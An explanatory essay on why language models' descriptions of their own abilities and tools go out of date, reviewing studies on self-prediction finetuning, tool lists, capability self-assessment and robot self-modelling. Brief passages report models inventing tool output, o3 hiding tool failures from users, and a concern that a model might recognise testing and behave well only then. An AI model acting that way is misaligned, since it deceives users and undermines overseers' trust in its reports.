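*On the functional self of LLMs* describes a base model as something like a simulator of everyone in its training text, which has no reason to identify with any of them. The model acquires beliefs such as "I am a large language model" in post-training. If so, its outdated description of itself was already wrong when it learned it. Blandfort and Pawar call this a "secondhand" self-model and note that it has no equivalent in survey research, because human respondents don't learn who they are from descriptions of other respondents.

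The opposing argument is that the answer depends on what counts as the same system. The online discussion of *The artificial self* lists several things a model's "self" could be, including the current context, the weights, the persona and the whole model family. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether it can browse is usually asking about the product, not a particular set of weights. The claim "ChatGPT cannot open web pages" was true of the product in March 2023 and became false when OpenAI added browsing. If the product is the self, a later version of ChatGPT that still makes this claim can meet all four conditions.

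This argument works for successors in one product line, but not for a Claude model that picked up the same sentence from pages about ChatGPT. That model is better described as misapplying an old description of another system. In both cases, the word "stale" is useful only if the age of the text matters. If pages about a rival's current assistant would mislead the model just as much, newer text won't fix the problem.

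Some self-descriptions have no accurate source. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, the first proper chatbot had no training text about the persona its developers wanted. It had only stories about robots and AIs that could usually do more than reply to messages. The first chatbots therefore could not have inherited a stale description from earlier ones. Fiction might have encouraged them to overclaim, but a self-description drawn from fiction fails the first condition because the robots never existed.

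### Tools added or withdrawn during a conversation

A model's information about its tools is often in its input, where it can go out of date within minutes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes how this information reaches the model under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI systems. The host software fetches a list of available tools, then gives the model each tool's name, description and request format.

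*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) includes a scripted test of what happens when a tool disappears. It used OpenHands, a software platform for AI agents:

1. The script created a report file and registered a tool that doubles a number. It sent the tool 21 and got back 42.
2. The server removed the tool.
3. The script called the tool again, using the definition it had saved. The request reached the server and failed, but the script could still read the report.
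4. The server registered the tool again, and the next call succeeded.

This shows that a tool's definition can remain after the tool is gone. It doesn't show what a model would say about its abilities, because the script determined which tool was called. A researcher could test this by removing a tool, giving the model the new list and asking what it can do. If the model still says it has the removed tool, it is probably drawing on the old list. If it was never given the new list, it just lacks the information that the tool is gone. If a tool were added instead, the model would make the opposite error and deny having it.

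Some evidence suggests that agents rely on old information even when newer information is available. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites an analysis of failures by agents that had been given summaries of earlier versions. These agents seemed to rely on expectations from the summaries without checking which tools they now had.

Agents also rely on outdated facts that have nothing to do with themselves. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read a shop's settings, which gave free shipping to orders of at least 100. The threshold then dropped to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said it did not qualify. A stale tool list may be another case of old text in the input, with no special connection to self-knowledge.

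Rereading the tool list doesn't always help either. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* points out that a request can stay valid in form while new software behind the tool changes where data goes or who can see it. The agent's account of what it can do with the tool is then out of date, even though the tool's name is current.

### A model trained on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar came closest to the before-and-after comparison that the clinical studies lack. They finetuned four models, training each one further on a small set of records of its own behaviour.

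The behaviour was a tendency to say yes. The questions asked whether a model had some trait, and in some of them "yes" affirmed the trait while in others "no" did. To take an invented pair, a risk-taker should say yes to "I enjoy taking risks" and no to "I avoid taking risks". A model that says yes to both is partly just agreeing. The researchers measured this as an acquiescence gap:

gap = rate of affirming the trait when "yes" affirms it − rate when "no" affirms it

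A model that affirms a trait 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second has a gap of 0.3. Different models agree with much the same questions overall, but their gaps barely correlate, so a generic description of AI assistants is little help in predicting a model's gaps.

The main experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers measured how often each model said yes to questions from 151 categories, sorted into groups of similar questions.
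2. They showed the model examples from a group and asked, "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" They trained it to reply with the measured number.
3. They tested its predictions on 40 categories that they had left out of the training.
4. They measured the finetuned model's behaviour again, and compared its predictions with both the new behaviour and the old.

The first three columns of figures are correlations. The last is the size of the change in the gap.

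| Model | Original model's predictions and its own behaviour | Finetuned model's predictions and its new behaviour | Finetuned model's predictions and the old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

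Every model became better at predicting its own behaviour, but training a model to describe itself also changed its behaviour. Qwen's predictions after training fit its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85), so they were partly out of date.

The Qwen case is the closest match to the paralysed patient. Qwen itself produced the outdated description, and the researchers measured both the earlier state and the change instead of relying on anyone's memory. But Qwen learned the description from the same training that made it outdated, whereas a stroke doesn't teach the patient anything about the arm. Qwen was also only slightly wrong, and about a tendency rather than an ability.

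In Blandfort and Pawar's table, as labelled, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old. Yet they give Llama as the example of a model that partly describes "the model it *used to be*", because its behaviour changed most. Two entries may have been swapped, but as the figures stand, only Qwen's clearly support the claim. If the labels are right, perhaps Llama's behaviour moved towards the self-descriptions it had learned.

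The correlations could also miss some staleness. If finetuning had raised every gap by the same amount, the predictions would correlate equally well with the old and new behaviour, even though they would all be too low.

Blandfort and Pawar describe the difficulty as a fixed-point problem. Let M₀ be the original model. Training on its record produces a second model, which may behave differently from the record. For the description to be right, the researchers need a model M that satisfies:

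finetune(M₀, behaviour of M) = M

Training the original model on M's record has to produce M itself. Gemma nearly met this condition after one round because its behaviour hardly changed. DeepSeek's behaviour changed even less, but its predictions were less accurate, so stable behaviour is not enough to ensure accuracy.

The models' gains in self-knowledge were also narrow. All four models' self-reports improved on the separate test of discrimination between applicants, partly because three of the models had come to behave more like other models, which made them easier to predict. After allowing for that, the correlations between self-reports and behavior had risen by 0.07 to 0.29. On sycophancy, however, Gemma's correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 and Llama's from zero to −0.24.

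Another training set taught models to predict features of a single reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but its self-reports about general tendencies barely changed (0.18 to 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model can only memorise such tendencies, because no single reply contains them. If they are right, only the memorised self-reports can go stale, because the model computes the others afresh each time.

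### Three explanations of a false self-report

Few developers train models on their own records, so most false self-reports need another explanation. Suppose an assistant has a search tool and says it can't search. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Staleness.** The model learned from text about systems without search. Its errors should match the abilities of those systems. It should deny features they lacked and claim features they had, even if developers have since removed them.
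- **A generic self-description.** The model says what AI assistants usually say about themselves. Other models should make the same errors whatever their own abilities, and the answers should be similar if the question is about AI assistants in general.
- **Missing session information.** The input doesn't mention the tool, so the model guesses. The errors should vanish once the model is told.

These predictions overlap. Developers train models on many of the same old web pages, so stale descriptions would also produce shared errors. If telling a model about its tool corrects its answer, the information could just as easily have overridden an old belief as filled a gap. Comparing existing assistants therefore can't separate the explanations, and researchers need to control which descriptions of its predecessors a model is trained on.

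There is reason to think such text affects models. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* reports that models pretrained on text about misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, become less aligned, and that text about well-behaved AIs has the opposite effect.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could start with two simple assistants, A and B, and 20 features that ordinary web pages don't associate with chatbots, such as looking up tide tables. A has features 1 to 10 and B has features 11 to 20. They write accurate, dated pages about each assistant. They make two copies of a base model and continue pretraining one on the pages about A and the other on the pages about B, presenting each assistant as the copy's predecessor. Both copies get the same post-training, which never mentions the features.

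Finally, the researchers connect both copies to the same ten features, half of them from each predecessor.

| Features | Assistant A | Assistant B | Both new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Had | Lacked | Have |
| 6–10 | Had | Lacked | Lack |
| 11–15 | Lacked | Had | Have |
| 16–20 | Lacked | Had | Lack |

They ask each copy about all 20 features, first with a system prompt that doesn't mention the features and then with one that lists the ten that copy has.

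If staleness is the cause, the two copies should make opposite mistakes. A's successor should claim features 6 to 10 and deny 11 to 15, while B's should deny 1 to 5 and claim 16 to 20. If the cause is a generic self-description, both copies should make the same mistakes, such as denying every feature, as should a copy of another company's base model. If the copies only lack information about the session, their mistakes should not depend on whether they succeeded A or B, and should disappear when the prompt lists the features.

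Perhaps the most likely result is that the copies make opposite mistakes without the list and none with it. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the copies would have lacked information and filled the gap with old text.

The researchers could test whether the age of the description matters by giving another pair of copies the same pages but presenting A and B as other companies' current assistants. If these copies made just as many mistakes, the cause would be applying another system's description to themselves, however recent it was.

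The pages might also affect the features. A copy trained on pages saying that assistants can't look up tide tables might become worse at looking them up, which would make its denial partly true. The researchers would have to check that each copy can use all ten features. They would also have to vary the number of pages, because a high concentration of them could have effects that a few old pages in an ordinary training set would not.

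### Loss, revision and correction

Language models usually gain abilities with each new version, whereas stroke patients lose them, so a deliberately damaged model is a closer parallel to the patient.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether four language models could detect their own quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. They reduced the models from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4 and asked them whether anything was wrong, whether they were quantised and how many bits their weights had. The 8-bit models answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit models reported quantisation more often, but results varied widely by quantisation method. Showing the models their own earlier answers didn't help consistently, although watching videos of themselves has helped some patients.

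The models' internal states did carry information about the change. A simple classifier that read these states could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly in some layers. Given only the models' text, it was right less than 40 per cent of the time, where chance is 33 per cent. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models lack a way to report what is in their internal states. They note that anosognosia comes from damage to monitoring that used to work, whereas language models probably never developed such monitoring.

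This is a good example of unawareness but a poor one of staleness, because the original models couldn't reliably report their own precision and so had no accurate description to go out of date. If the damage hardly showed in the text, the models may also have lost little of their ability to answer those questions.

Patients and language models also differ in how they revise a self-model. People normally learn from failed attempts, so a patient's failure to revise needs explaining. A language model's weights don't change between rounds of training, so an outdated self-description stays in them by default.

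Training can change a model's self-reports even when the training data contains nothing about the model. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models more harmful in general. They then finetuned the same models on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, and their ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

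The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, whereas a description left over from before the finetuning would have stayed the same. They fell further than the measured harmfulness, especially in the two smaller models, as if those models had gone back to describing themselves as harmless too early. But Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. That score can stay high after most replies have improved, so the self-ratings may have been more accurate than they look. The high ratings may also have occurred simply because a model trained to give wrong answers gave a wrong answer about whether it is harmful.

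Patients and language models differ most visibly in how they respond to correction. A patient may agree with the doctor that the arm is paralysed and deny it again moments later. For a language model, one accurate line in the system prompt can correct a mistake about a tool, although the weights stay the same and the mistake may return in a conversation without that line. Qwen resembles the patient in how its error arose, but the resemblance would be much closer if Qwen kept predicting its old behaviour even with the new figures in its input.

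## Ways to keep a self-model current

Someone has to write that accurate line and change it whenever the tools change. Some robots can update their self-models without help, by moving and comparing the result with their prediction.

### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that could work out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far it was tilting. Its software started with eight body parts and no information about how they fitted together, and then ran this loop:

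1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The software searched for 15 possible bodies that could explain the recording.
3. It looked for the movement on which these 15 candidates disagreed most about what the sensors would record.
4. The robot made that movement, and the software used the new recording to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 rounds, the software took the most accurate candidate and used it to plan a way of walking.
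6. The robot walked that way.

The third step makes the loop efficient. If every candidate predicts that a movement will tip the robot to the left, seeing it tip left does little to show which candidate is right. The researchers ran the loop 30 times and compared it with two versions that used random movements. Every run had 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations, but the software found the right arrangement of parts more often when it chose its movements.

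The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg and repeated the comparison. The software started from its best model of the intact body and again had 16 movements to find out what had changed. Movements chosen by the software again worked better than random ones. The software then used the revised model to plan a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover couldn't try hundreds of thousands of movements, because it might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff".

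The robot could not compare its model with its actual body. The researchers found that candidate models tended to be more accurate when they agreed with one another, but the correlation was only 0.43, so agreement was a rough guide at best. In the search after the damage, the software could change the lengths of the parts but not their arrangement, so it could detect a shortened leg but not an extra one.

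Later robots used cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a self-model to predict whether any part of a robot's body would occupy a given point in space when its joints were in a given position. The predictions were accurate to about 1 per cent of the robot's workspace. The robot could use them to plan movements, and to detect, locate and recover from damage.

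The robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) carries a camera. Its self-model uses the camera's view and the motor commands to predict how the robot will move. When the researchers replaced the right hind leg with a damaged one, the self-model's predictions became outdated. A second model used the camera images to estimate how the robot had actually moved, and the software retrained the self-model until its predictions matched those estimates.

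The second model never receives the motor commands, so it can't record an attempted step as a completed one. Stroke patients who claim to have moved a paralysed arm may be mistaking an attempt for a movement, if their feeling of movement comes from a prediction that goes unchecked. But the robot still needs accurate evidence, and if the damage had affected its camera, the software might have retrained the self-model on false measurements.

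### What each method can update in a language model

A language model's skill, its access to tools and the state of the current session change for different reasons, so no single method is best for all three.

| Method | Skill | Access | State of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the deployment in the system prompt | Only in general terms | Yes, if the description is accurate | Only if software updates it |
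| Test an ability before answering | Yes, if something can check the result | Yes | Yes |
| Supply a record of recent results | Yes, for similar tasks | Partly | No |
| Train on current descriptions or measured ability | Yes, until the ability changes | Only by teaching a rule | Only by teaching a rule |

### Describing the deployment in the system prompt

An operator can write, "Today is 7 October 2026. You can search the web. You cannot see earlier conversations." The model then has the facts in its input and doesn't need to rely on old training text. This adds a few dozen tokens to each conversation and requires no training.

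Models can make good use of such information, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents did when they had a clock.

Some facts in developers' own prompts, such as the assistant's name in Anthropic's, are true wherever the model runs. Others, such as the line about background work in the unconfirmed GPT-5.2 prompt, need checking whenever the software changes.

Operators can largely prevent outdated prompts by having the software generate the tool descriptions from the same settings that connect the tools. But a listed tool can still break afterward, and o3 often hid such failures from the user.

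A system prompt is less useful for correcting a model's account of its skill. An operator could measure the model's accuracy and write, "You solve about 80 per cent of these problems." This might correct the model's overall confidence, but it wouldn't help the model identify the problems it gets wrong.

### Testing an ability before speaking about it

When a user asks whether an assistant can search, the assistant can run a search before answering, and when the user asks whether an attachment has arrived, it can try to open the file. The answer is then based on the deployment at that moment, even if the training text or system prompt describes it differently.

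A good test of an ability would fail if the ability were missing. Looking up this morning's exchange rate is a better test of search than looking up the capital of France, which the model could name without receiving any search results. Bongard and his colleagues' software followed the same principle when it chose movements for which its candidate models of the robot's body predicted different outcomes.

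The test also has to produce a real result. Some of the models described earlier wrote a request for a tool, then invented its output without waiting for it to run. They would seem to pass any test based only on their final answer, so the surrounding software needs to confirm that the tool ran.

Skill is harder to test, because an attempted translation or proof may be wrong without the model detecting it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared several ways for a model to judge whether it could solve a problem. They scored each method with a measure called macro F1. For the decision to attempt a problem, they calculated:

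F1 = 2 × c × r / (c + r)

Here c is the share of attempted problems that the model could solve, and r is the share of solvable problems that it attempted. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for declining, which is calculated in the same way. A model that attempts exactly the problems it can solve scores 1. A model that can solve 80 problems out of 100 and attempts all of them scores 0.89 for attempting and 0 for declining, so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

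On mathematics problems, it was much easier to predict whether the model Qwen3-4B would be correct from answers it had written than from the question alone. Untrained methods that used only the question, such as measuring how strongly the model favoured "Yes" when asked if it could answer correctly, scored at most 0.57. Using the probability of the least likely token in one written answer as a measure of confidence scored 0.76, and checking how many of five written answers agreed scored 0.78.

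The disadvantage is that the model has to write up to five full solutions before deciding whether to attempt the problem. Agreement among them can also be misleading, since the model may make the same mistake five times. Inspecting a finished attempt can increase overconfidence, as it did for one of Kaddour and colleagues' agents. For code, running an independent set of tests would be a better check.

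Some tests would do harm. An assistant shouldn't email a customer to find out if it has permission to send email. The software could instead check the permission or send a message to a test account.

### Supplying a record of recent results

The software around a model can save the outcome of each task and put recent outcomes into the model's input. An assistant that reads invoices might receive the note, "Of the last 20 invoices, 14 were correct. All six errors were on handwritten invoices." This helps the model judge whether it will read the next invoice correctly better than a general statement about accuracy would.

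Models differ in how much they learn from such records, as GPT-5's time estimates and GPT-4.1's coding forecasts showed. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a separate model made better use of the record, so an operator might get better forecasts by having other software produce them from the record.

A record also has to be long enough to be reliable and recent enough to be relevant. If the success rate is p and the record covers n independent tasks, the typical error of the estimate is:

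standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

The standard error of a success rate is about 10 percentage points for 14 successes in 20 tasks. For 140 successes in 200 tasks, it is about 3 points, but the older results may come from a different version of the model. If an update raises the model's success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, and 15 of the last 20 results date from before the update, the recorded success rate will be about 50 per cent. The operator should label each result with the model version and the tools available, and drop or discount results from earlier versions.

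A record contains only what the model has tried. An assistant that wrongly believes it can't search will never search, so its record will never show a successful search that could correct the belief. The operator can avoid this by making the assistant test each new tool once, even if it says it doesn't have that tool.

Someone also has to decide which results count as successes. This is easy if a program can run the code, but expensive if a lawyer has to read the contract. A record of past results can show that a tool has been unreliable, but not whether it is working now.

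### Training a model to judge its own ability

The fourth method changes the model's weights. Developers should use it to teach the model to check its tool list to see what it can access, since any fixed claim about access will be wrong in some deployments.

A developer can update a model's account of its own skill by training it on measurements of what it can do. To check whether such training was necessary, Yang and colleagues first asked models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, to choose whether to solve each of 490 mathematics problems or delegate it to a stronger system. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right when the researchers tested it separately.

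They then trained six smaller models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from OLMo2, as follows:

1. The model attempted each training problem five times.
2. The researchers labelled the problem "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. In mathematics, one correct answer was enough for "solve". In science, where the questions were multiple choice and the model could guess, it needed at least three.
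3. They trained the model to choose the right label before attempting the problem.
4. After training, they measured the model's ability again on test problems and compared its choices with the new results.

The mathematics label is lenient, because one success in five attempts is enough for a problem to be labelled "solve". If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts therefore has a 67 per cent chance of receiving the label. Yang and colleagues also tried stricter rules, and the training worked about as well.

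The study compared four kinds of training. Three taught the model by example, using the label alone, the label with the model's own explanation, or the label with an explanation from a much larger model. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and decision and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise.

The Qwen3 models needed a warm-up stage in reinforcement learning because they chose "solve" so consistently. Their repeated decisions on a problem nearly all received the same reward, which gave the training nothing to reinforce. The researchers began with problems on which a model's 16 sampled decisions included both choices. Without this step, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems.

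The table gives averages for the six models. "Ability kept" is the model's accuracy at solving problems after training, as a percentage of its accuracy before.

| Training | Macro F1, mathematics | Macro F1, science | Ability kept, mathematics | Ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Label alone | 0.48 | 0.39 | 33.7% | 19.9% |
| Label and own explanation | 0.71 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 87.6% |
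| Label and larger model's explanation | 0.71 | 0.62 | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 100.8% | 102.0% |

Training on labels alone often destroyed the ability that the labels described. Over three rounds of this training in science, Qwen3-4B's decisions fitted the original labels more closely, but its accuracy at solving problems collapsed, so its decisions became a less accurate guide to what it could now do. The labels had been correct when the researchers made them, so the training in effect created a stale self-model.

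Reinforcement learning also used the old labels, but they did not go out of date because training left the model's ability almost unchanged. New measurements after training gave a different label for 4.5 per cent of problems, no more than the 5.4 per cent expected from chance variation between measurements. If a developer later made the model much better at mathematics, its old judgements might well become too pessimistic, though the study didn't test this.

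It did test a related case, in which one model's decisions determined which problems another model attempted. With decisions trained for it, Qwen3-1.7B attempted almost exactly the share of problems it could solve. With decisions trained for the stronger Qwen3-8B, it attempted about 11 percentage points too many. Across all the pairings, though, the average error rose from 4.9 to 7.2 points, so using another model's self-assessment was often only a little worse than using the model's own.

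The gains in mathematics were statistically clear and useful. Qwen3-4B solved 69 per cent of the test problems by itself. When it chose 73 problems to delegate to a much larger model, the combined accuracy was 80 per cent. Delegating 73 problems at random gave 72 per cent, and delegating every problem gave 86 per cent. Choosing took about 0.4 seconds per problem.

A model can choose to solve about as many problems as it is able to and still misjudge which ones it can solve. After training with a larger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4 per cent of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8 per cent. But only 79.0 per cent of its decisions about whether to solve a problem were right, so it would have made fewer mistakes by attempting them all. With reinforcement learning, 87.8 per cent of its decisions were right.

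In science, reinforcement learning had a small advantage, and for the largest Qwen3 model, training on explanations gave better decisions. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier on its internal states. For the two smallest Qwen3 models, this kept all of their ability but gave a macro F1 of about 0.70 in mathematics, compared with about 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

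A model could also score well just by learning which problems are hard for every model. Yang and colleagues tested this on 722 Python problems that none of the training had covered. When they controlled for the success rate of another model, OLMoE, Qwen3's decisions still correlated with its own success rate (0.22 to 0.32). Its decisions correlated much more weakly with OLMoE's success rate when they controlled for Qwen3's own (0.04 to 0.09).

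This is some evidence of self-knowledge beyond a generic description, and it is stronger than what Blandfort and Pawar found for untrained models. But OLMoE is only one fairly small model. Averaging over many models, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would better estimate a problem's general difficulty and might explain more of Qwen3's decisions.

This method requires problems with known answers, several attempts at each, and a new round of training whenever the model's ability changes substantially. Yang and colleagues also used the trained decisions to pick medical exam questions for further training, which improved the models' accuracy. That is a sensible use of a self-model, but successful training would make the model's assessment of those questions outdated.

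### Making behaviour and self-description agree

Anyone training a model to describe itself has to decide which version it should describe. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A" and asked it to predict how its answer would change without the hint. Training raised the share of predictions that were completely right from 9 to 83 per cent. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen reached 58 per cent, which suggests that Qwen had some advantage in predicting itself.

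But the correct answers came from Qwen before this training, so the finetuned model was learning to describe the original model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that explaining the original model is more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation. They are probably right for researchers studying the original model, but a user who asks the finetuned model about itself could get a slightly outdated explanation.

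A proposal by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, is to train models directly for self-consistency. Most training scores each answer separately. They would also score how well a model's answers to related questions fit together. For instance, its answer to a factual question shouldn't change when the user mentions a preferred answer. A model's account of what it does should likewise match what it does. One version of the proposal maximises:

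ordinary training objective + λ × consistency score

The number λ sets the weight given to consistency. For a self-assessment of skill, the researchers would ask the model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, sample many answers, and compare its estimate with the share that are correct. This requires an outside source of correct answers, because without one the model could be consistent but wrong.

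Pres and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a model's self-description and behaviour agree. Self-description training changes the description to fit the behaviour, while self-alignment training changes the behaviour to fit the description. Self-alignment training can be desirable when, for example, a model says it doesn't flatter users but does, because the developer would rather stop the flattery than train the model to admit to it.

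Changing behaviour is the wrong remedy for an outdated account of ability. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of a set of problems but says that it can solve only 50. Training could make the two figures agree by correcting the claim or by making the model worse. To see when the second would happen, let A be the share of problems the model solves and C the share it claims to solve, and suppose that training maximises:

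A − λ × |C − A|

If C stays at 0.5 and λ is 2, the model scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 at its present ability of 0.8. If its ability falls to 0.5, it scores 0.5, so training would reward it for getting worse. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.5, so the model scores higher by keeping its ability. If training can also change C, the best solution for either value of λ is to keep the ability and correct the claim, but training won't necessarily find it.

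Changing a model's behaviour to match its claims about tool access can only help by making the model do less. A model that wrongly denies having a search tool could become consistent by never using it, but training can't give the tool to a model that falsely claims to have one.

Pres and colleagues recognise that training could make a model consistent in an unhelpful way, for example by making it so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can change. They also mention updating one side while keeping the other fixed. For ability, this means measuring what the model can do, holding that fixed as far as possible, and changing only the description. The developer still has to measure the ability again afterwards, as Yang and colleagues did, because of the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar describe.

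Their paper also discusses the safety concern that strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to form a stable internal representation of itself, because one representation is more compact than many separate descriptions. Such a model might be better at recognising when researchers are testing it, and could behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. But this assumes that the training produced faithful descriptions, not just ones that match the model's behaviour in the situations the researchers checked.

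### An assistant that gains search and loses memory

Suppose a rail company's assistant can remember earlier conversations but can't search the web. On Monday, the company adds a search tool and switches memory off. On Tuesday, a passenger asks, "Can you check whether the 8.15 to Leeds is on time, and do you remember which seat I like?"

The assistant has several outdated sources of information about its abilities. Its training text includes many statements that AI assistants can't search, and its system prompt still lists memory of earlier conversations as a feature. The passenger used that feature last week and reasonably expects it to work. An assistant that relied on these sources would deny being able to check the train and might invent a seat preference.

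It should instead proceed as follows:

1. **Check the current tool list.** The software generates this list from the company's settings. It includes search, so the assistant should disregard what its training suggests about not having it.
2. **Run the search.** The list shows that the assistant has access, but only a result shows that the tool is working and that the information about the train has arrived.
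3. **Check the memory setting and any saved notes.** The software reports that memory is off, and the input contains no notes. The assistant should trust this report over the old line in the system prompt. Without the report, the missing notes would not settle the matter, because memory might be on with nothing saved.
4. **Answer from the results.** The assistant should report what it found and what it can't access, without guessing at the reason for the change.

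If the search finds a delay, a good answer would be, "The 8.15 to Leeds is running about ten minutes late. I can't access our earlier conversations, so I don't know which seat you prefer. If you tell me, I can use that for the rest of this conversation."

The assistant shouldn't say that it has never had a memory, because the passenger knows otherwise. It also shouldn't say that the company has deleted the passenger's preferences, since the saved notes may still be in storage after memory is switched off. If the system prompt gives the date of the change, the assistant can add that memory has been off since Monday.

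If the search tool returns an error, the assistant should say that the search failed, that it therefore doesn't know whether the train is on time, and that the passenger can ask it to try again or check the departure board. Saying "I can't search the web" would be misleading, because the assistant has the tool and has just tried to use it.

The company should delete the old line about memory, even if the assistant handled the conflict correctly this time. It should also discard or relabel any performance records from before Monday. It doesn't need to retrain the model to correct either answer. If the company switches memory back on next week, the same procedure will produce a different answer about the seat.
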